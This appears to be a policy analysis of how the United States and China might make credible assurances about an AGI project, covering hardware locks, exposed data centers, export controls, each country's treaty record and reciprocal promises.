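Automatic degradation would disable or destroy some of a state's own assets if it struck first. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that cuts power to important American military data centers when sensors detect an American first strike. They note that China may already have a manual version, since its hackers have kept hidden access to American infrastructure. The punishment could be temporary or permanent. The United States could try to escape it by building new data centers without the switch.

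The nuclear deal with Iran included a partly automatic penalty known as snapback. Under a 2015 UN Security Council resolution, any party to the deal could notify the Council that another party was seriously violating it. UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that decision, so Russia could not use its own veto to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany gave notice in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September.

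The rule worked as its drafters intended, but Russia and China refused to recognize the restored sanctions on Iran. A punishment can therefore take effect automatically under the law and still depend on other governments to enforce it. Iran was also much weaker than the countries that punished it, while an American government with a decisive advantage would be stronger than anyone trying to punish it. A switch inside American data centers would not need foreign enforcement, but Americans could disconnect it more easily.

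A false alarm could be disastrous. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, apparently because it had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false. An automatic system might have no person to make that judgment. If a trigger had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 years would be about 18 percent. China would also have a reason to fake an American attack, because a successful deception would disable American forces.

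The designers could let an international body cancel the punishment, as the Security Council could in Iran's case. That would reduce the risk of mistaken punishment, but a state with a decisive advantage might force the body to cancel a deserved punishment.

### Data centers left open to attack

The United States could also reassure China by leaving its data centers exposed to attack, so that China could still stop the project if it became dangerous. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states agree to build large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and not to fortify them. They also suggest off-switches that states would control jointly. They model the proposal on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which kept the United States and the Soviet Union vulnerable to each other's missiles.

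This would need less new technology than the other strong locks, and a government could not quickly reverse its physical part. Hendrycks and his coauthors estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. China would probably notice the construction and have years to respond.

Protection against hackers is different because it is invisible and every project needs it to keep thieves from copying its models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and that situation would be dangerously unstable. China might then have to choose between bombing American territory and doing nothing.

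In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller adds that vulnerability reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage. That would be hard to arrange in the United States, where several private companies own many data centers and much of the capacity is redundant. A national project that concentrated its work at a few sites would be easier to stop. But once the project had trained a model, the government could copy the weights elsewhere. Exposed data centers would therefore protect China less once the American government had AGI.

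### Who could undo a lock

Any lock that could restrain an aggressive president would also restrain one elected to change the rules. Congress can repeal a law it regrets, but it could not on its own remove a rule from chips that needed China's signature. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would now give up its sovereignty in such a fundamental way, and call it "far from obvious" that it should. They offer escrow, active shields and automatic degradation only as ideas for a time when the danger of war seemed much greater.

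Petrie and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a worldwide system for controlling AI chips. If chips needed a license to operate, for example, a government could switch off the chips of a company or political group it disliked. To guard against this, Petrie and colleagues would require several major states to approve each rule. Aarne and Petrie would also keep the controls off personal devices and always allow some basic computing.

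Requiring everyone's consent makes it harder to adopt an abusive rule, but also to remove a bad one. Under the voting system described above, a majority could keep renewing an outdated limit while a single state that benefited from it blocked any replacement. The requirement could also prevent a necessary new rule, because the state most willing to take risks could veto it. Aarne and Petrie consider writing permanent limits on future rules into the system but doubt that this is technically feasible.

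### What could be built now

| Mechanism | Possible now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty clauses | Writing them, training models on them and auditing changes | Reliable compliance, and proof that the military uses the same model |
| Rule-enforcing chips | Basic security features, seals and cameras | Enclosures that can resist a government |
| Computing escrow | Housing chips abroad and using them remotely | A trusted host and a way to prevent rescue |
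| Active shields | Simple limits on range or location | Sensors that neither side can fool |
| Automatic degradation | Manual power switches | A dependable way to detect a first strike |
| Exposed data centers | Remote sites and a pledge not to fortify them | A way to stop copies of a finished model |

The chips are the furthest along of the technical locks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that secure cryptographic functions on chips would take one to three years and tamper-evident chips one to five. Petrie and colleagues expect a full version to take several years and suggest starting with improvised versions, in which a modified network card serves as the guarantee processor and the computer erases its memory if sensors detect an intruder. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) likewise favors equipment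 that operators could quickly add to existing data centers.

Such equipment could help China check what American chips had done, but it could not yet stop an American government that controlled the building and was willing to be caught.

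## How China might read American assurances

An American pledge about AGI would reach a Chinese government that already has firm opinions about American AI policy. Chinese officials usually state these opinions to persuade foreigners, so their statements are better evidence of what China wants from the United States than of what its leaders privately fear. Chinese military writers and academics provide some of the missing evidence, but they do not speak for the leadership.

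### Official complaints about American aims

Chinese officials seldom mention AGI. They usually complain that the United States treats AI as a contest and tries to shut China out. Asked about US-China rivalry in June 2026, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry," according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, was gentler, telling *Newsweek* that the two countries should install "guardrails and brakes" together instead of running an arms race, according to ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026).

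American proposals for restraint can meet the same suspicion. Amodei's September plan for slowing AI proposed coordinating with China while continuing to limit chip sales. China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering," and the state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the plan a "Cold War playbook," according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Chinese experts cited in Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) think the Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse to stop share the goal of containing China. An American offer to pause would therefore have to address what happens to the American lead.

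People outside the government are sometimes blunter. ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) reports that Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, told a conference in Malaysia that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance." Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, argues that the last three American administrations regarded China as their most important competitor in AI. A Chinese leader who agreed with Cai might worry more about America's existing intentions than about a later change in them (the type shift problem).

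### What Chinese military writers expect

The Chinese army's publications on AI are mostly about using it. For *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) read more than 100 articles from 16 journals with ties to the army. They found that the army sees AI as central to "intelligentization," its term for modernizing through AI. The army's most ambitious goal is to match or exceed American military capabilities by mid-century. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed over 370 articles from the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, and found high hopes for AI alongside worries about malfunctions, biased data and enemy manipulation.

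AGI does appear in this literature, in Rong and Hu's *PLA Daily* article *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. Hu Xiaofeng is prominent, and by 2020 his recorded lectures on the science of war had more than 33 million plays on the army's education platform. According to an editor's note with the article, technology keeps changing the face of war but has not changed its violent nature or coercive purpose. The article shows that well-placed officers take AGI seriously, but it does not show that their commanders expect AGI to decide the contest with the United States.

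American actions may influence these officers more than American statements do. After the United States used AI in its 2026 campaign against Iran, *PLA Daily* said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point" and urged the army to adopt AI faster, according to Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*.

### Whether Beijing sees a finish line

After the release of ChatGPT, policy circles in Washington came to believe that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly and give a decisive strategic advantage to whoever built it first, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes.

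There is good evidence that Chinese leaders did not share this view, at least through 2025. In September of that year, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke concluded in The Wire China that China was not racing toward AGI. They wrote that most of its influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, that its top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. The government has instead set targets for using AI across the economy. Its 2025 "AI+" plan calls for more than 70 percent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly contrasts several Chinese races with the American obsession with one. Mazarr adds that, by most accounts, Chinese experts expect gradual competition and see no moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching.

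This evidence has limits. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, called for attention to AGI development, although the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI." Some companies are more ambitious than the state; Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named artificial superintelligence as a goal in 2025. A secret project would not appear in policy documents.

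China's emphasis on applications may also reflect its shortage of chips. The analyst Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that the United States would have the decisive advantage if the competition depended only on computing power and the race to AGI. That gives China a reason to compete on applications instead. Its priorities could change if it obtained enough chips or became convinced that AGI was close.

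If Chinese leaders doubt that AGI will be decisive, they have less reason to attack an American project. In the earlier example, state B estimated a 12.5 percent risk of domination, partly because it saw a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage was possible. If it put that chance at 10 percent, the risk would be only 2.5 percent, and B would wait without any assurance. An American promise not to destroy the Chinese state would then address a fear that Beijing did not yet have, and would do nothing about its complaints over chips and Taiwan. The promise could become valuable later if Chinese leaders came to believe that AGI would be decisive.

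### Chip controls as a contrary signal

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. American officials say the controls protect national security, but Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold back its high-tech industries. Because the controls also hurt American companies, they are a credible sign that Washington is determined to stay ahead.

American limits on chip sales to China have changed often, even under one president. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. It reversed that decision in July and said in December that it would allow sales of the more powerful H200. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that in November 2026 the H200 was still the best chip China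 could buy with a license.

The latest restriction came on November 16, 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Chinese companies had been remotely training models on American chips in foreign data centers. The new rule restricts chip exports to data centers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. According to Sputnik's *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026), overseas centers that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies must obtain an American license within 90 days, and officials will consider each application separately. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) gives one threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance," a measure in US export rules. Only about 760 Nvidia H100 chips are needed to reach that threshold.

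China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry had already objected in October, when Washington told federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI.

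The rule particularly undermines any promise of shared benefits, because it shows that Washington is willing to cut off rented computing power. ABC News reports that Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to the most advanced computing.

A government that feared a Chinese AGI would want export controls even if it had no plans for conquest, so the controls do not prove that the United States wants to dominate China. But if Washington gave China a pledge and kept the controls, it would have to explain why the two were compatible. The pledge might be more convincing if it included conditions for relaxing the controls.

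### American promises, kept and broken

The Iran nuclear deal is the most damaging precedent because China was a party to it. Trump withdrew in May 2018, less than three years after the deal was reached, even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. The United States also joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump. AI policy has also been reversed by a new president. In 2023 Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

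An older dispute concerns a promise to China itself. In a joint communiqué of August 1982, the United States said it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually. Reagan privately recorded that the reduction depended on China's continued commitment to a peaceful solution. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. The United States thinks China's military buildup justifies such sales, while China regards them as a broken promise. An assurance about AGI could cause a similar dispute if the United States attached unpublished conditions.

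The record is better for treaties that the Senate approved. The United States has kept the Antarctic Treaty since 1961 and the Outer Space Treaty since 1967. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it destroyed its declared stockpile under international inspection. The work outlasted four presidents and ended in 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. Even with two treaties that it later abandoned, it stayed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for 30 years and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles for 31, and it left the second only after accusing Russia of cheating. An AGI promise that lasted 30 years might be enough for a rival that expected to catch up before then.

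But most of these treaties restricted things the United States did not much want, such as nerve gas or bases in Antarctica. China would have good reason to expect a ratified treaty to last longer than a president's promise, but less reason to expect the United States to keep either if breaking it would bring supremacy.

The 2026 talks also count in America's favor. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would go beyond the terms of the dialogue announced in September. After the summit he said the two presidents had agreed that AI must not carry out major military actions autonomously. This would extend the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons to other forces.

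The official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), is more general. It says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention an agreement on military decisions. It also says the presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for strategic stability, and that Trump told Xi the United States does not support Taiwan independence. The two governments may have emphasized different parts of the same conversation. But unless they publish a common text, neither can easily accuse the other of breaking an agreement.

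### China's own offers

China has also made promises about AI. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls on countries to respect one another's sovereignty and opposes using AI to interfere in their internal affairs. This is close to the pledge Patell and Guest want from the United States. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which calls for common technical standards and safe, controllable AI. China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters.

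These proposals appeal most to countries that fear exclusion from the benefits of AI. China's foreign ministry repeated in September 2026 that it wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Chinese companies also release many of their best models for anyone to download. This is useful to others, but it is also good strategy. In *China’s AI Strategy*, the political economist Di recommends using cheap open-source AI to win influence in other countries.

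The offers have many of the same weaknesses as American ones.

| Chinese offer | What others can observe | What China would lose by breaking it | Would it survive a shift in power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge to respect sovereignty | Only the text | Some reputation | Doubtful, because nothing enforces it |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Its rules, budget and members | Influence over the other members | Possibly, if those members had real power |
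| Open models | The models themselves | Users and goodwill | Yes for models already released, but not for later ones |

A dishonest government could make all three offers. Open models are the most dependable of the three because China cannot take back copies people have downloaded, but it could stop releasing its best models once they became strategically important.

China also has a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions centered on Tsinghua University in Beijing that began work in February 2025. Its leaders include the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Some of these experts appear genuinely worried about catastrophic risks.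 But the association mainly represents China abroad, and it does not test advanced models itself, although some of its members do. Singer and colleagues think the government supports the association largely because the government wants a part in international discussions.

The association gives American experts people to talk to, but its relationship with the Chinese government is unclear. Washington has made contact harder by putting one of the association's members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on an export blacklist.

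### If China ran the project

Suppose China, not the United States, started a national AGI project. Washington would want a promise that China would not use AGI to destroy the United States or coerce its allies. It would also want evidence of how much computing power the project had and what the Chinese army planned to do with the results. It would probably ask for a promise about Taiwan too, which Beijing would refuse to give. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 provides for "non-peaceful means" to prevent the island's permanent separation.

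American officials would have precedents of their own for doubting China's word. In 2015 Xi said at the White House that China did not intend to militarize the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. By 2018 China had put missiles, which it described as defensive, on three of its artificial islands there. In the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, China promised that Hong Kong would keep its freedoms for 50 years after its return in 1997. Britain considers the national security law Beijing imposed in 2020 a serious breach, while China says the law restored order. Hong Kong may be an example of the power shift problem, because Britain's economy was larger than China's in 1984 but only about a fifth of its size by 2020.

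China's record also has good points. The political scientist M. Taylor Fravel found that it had offered compromises in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949. China has also repeatedly affirmed its 1964 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. This record would reassure Washington somewhat, but probably not enough.

Chinese institutions would also make a Chinese promise harder to trust. An American president faces elections, courts and a Congress that another party may control. China's legislature removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018 by 2,958 votes to 2, and no court can overrule the party's leaders. Xi's long rule makes sudden reversals after an election less of a concern, but nobody knows what his successor will want.

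Outsiders would also find it harder to detect a Chinese breach, because Chinese journalists and employees have less freedom to expose secrets. Inspections under equal rules would therefore give Washington more new information than they gave Beijing, and China might consider this unfair. American officials would probably trust export controls more than any Chinese assurance, because controls limit what China can build regardless of its intentions. The United States would then be asking China to rely on a kind of promise that American officials would not rely on themselves.

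### Reciprocal promises and domestic politics

If both countries made the same promise, each would have more reason to keep it, because breaking it would also mean losing the other's restraint. Suppose the United States could gain 50 by breaking a promise but would lose 20 in reputation. It would break a one-sided promise. If China had promised similar restraint, worth 40 to the United States, the United States would lose 60 in all by breaking the deal, so it would keep its word. But if an American lead in AGI reduced the value of Chinese restraint to 10, the United States would lose only 30 and would break its promise. Reciprocal assurances are therefore easier to trust while the two countries are nearly equal.

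The two countries' dependence on each other could reinforce such a deal. China needs foreign chips and the United States needs the rare earth metals that China refines, so each government could threaten to withhold its supplies if the other broke its word. However, both are trying to become less dependent. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s as the country tried to develop its own chips, and that Washington wanted to reduce its economic risks without cutting ties.

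A reciprocal promise would be easier to defend in American politics than a concession to China. But the race itself is a popular argument, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke observe that AI companies invoke the threat of a Chinese AGI to oppose regulation at home. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global AI regulation. A limited exchange with Xi would fit that position better than a new international authority.

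Xi could make a commitment more quickly and would face less open opposition. But his government has put economic growth first and would struggle to defend a deal that seemed to accept permanent second place. His insistence on "respect, fairness and reciprocity" suggests he would reject one-sided inspection. Both leaders could more easily accept matching promises about narrow dangers, such as autonomous military action or AI-assisted terrorism, than a promise about who may build AGI.
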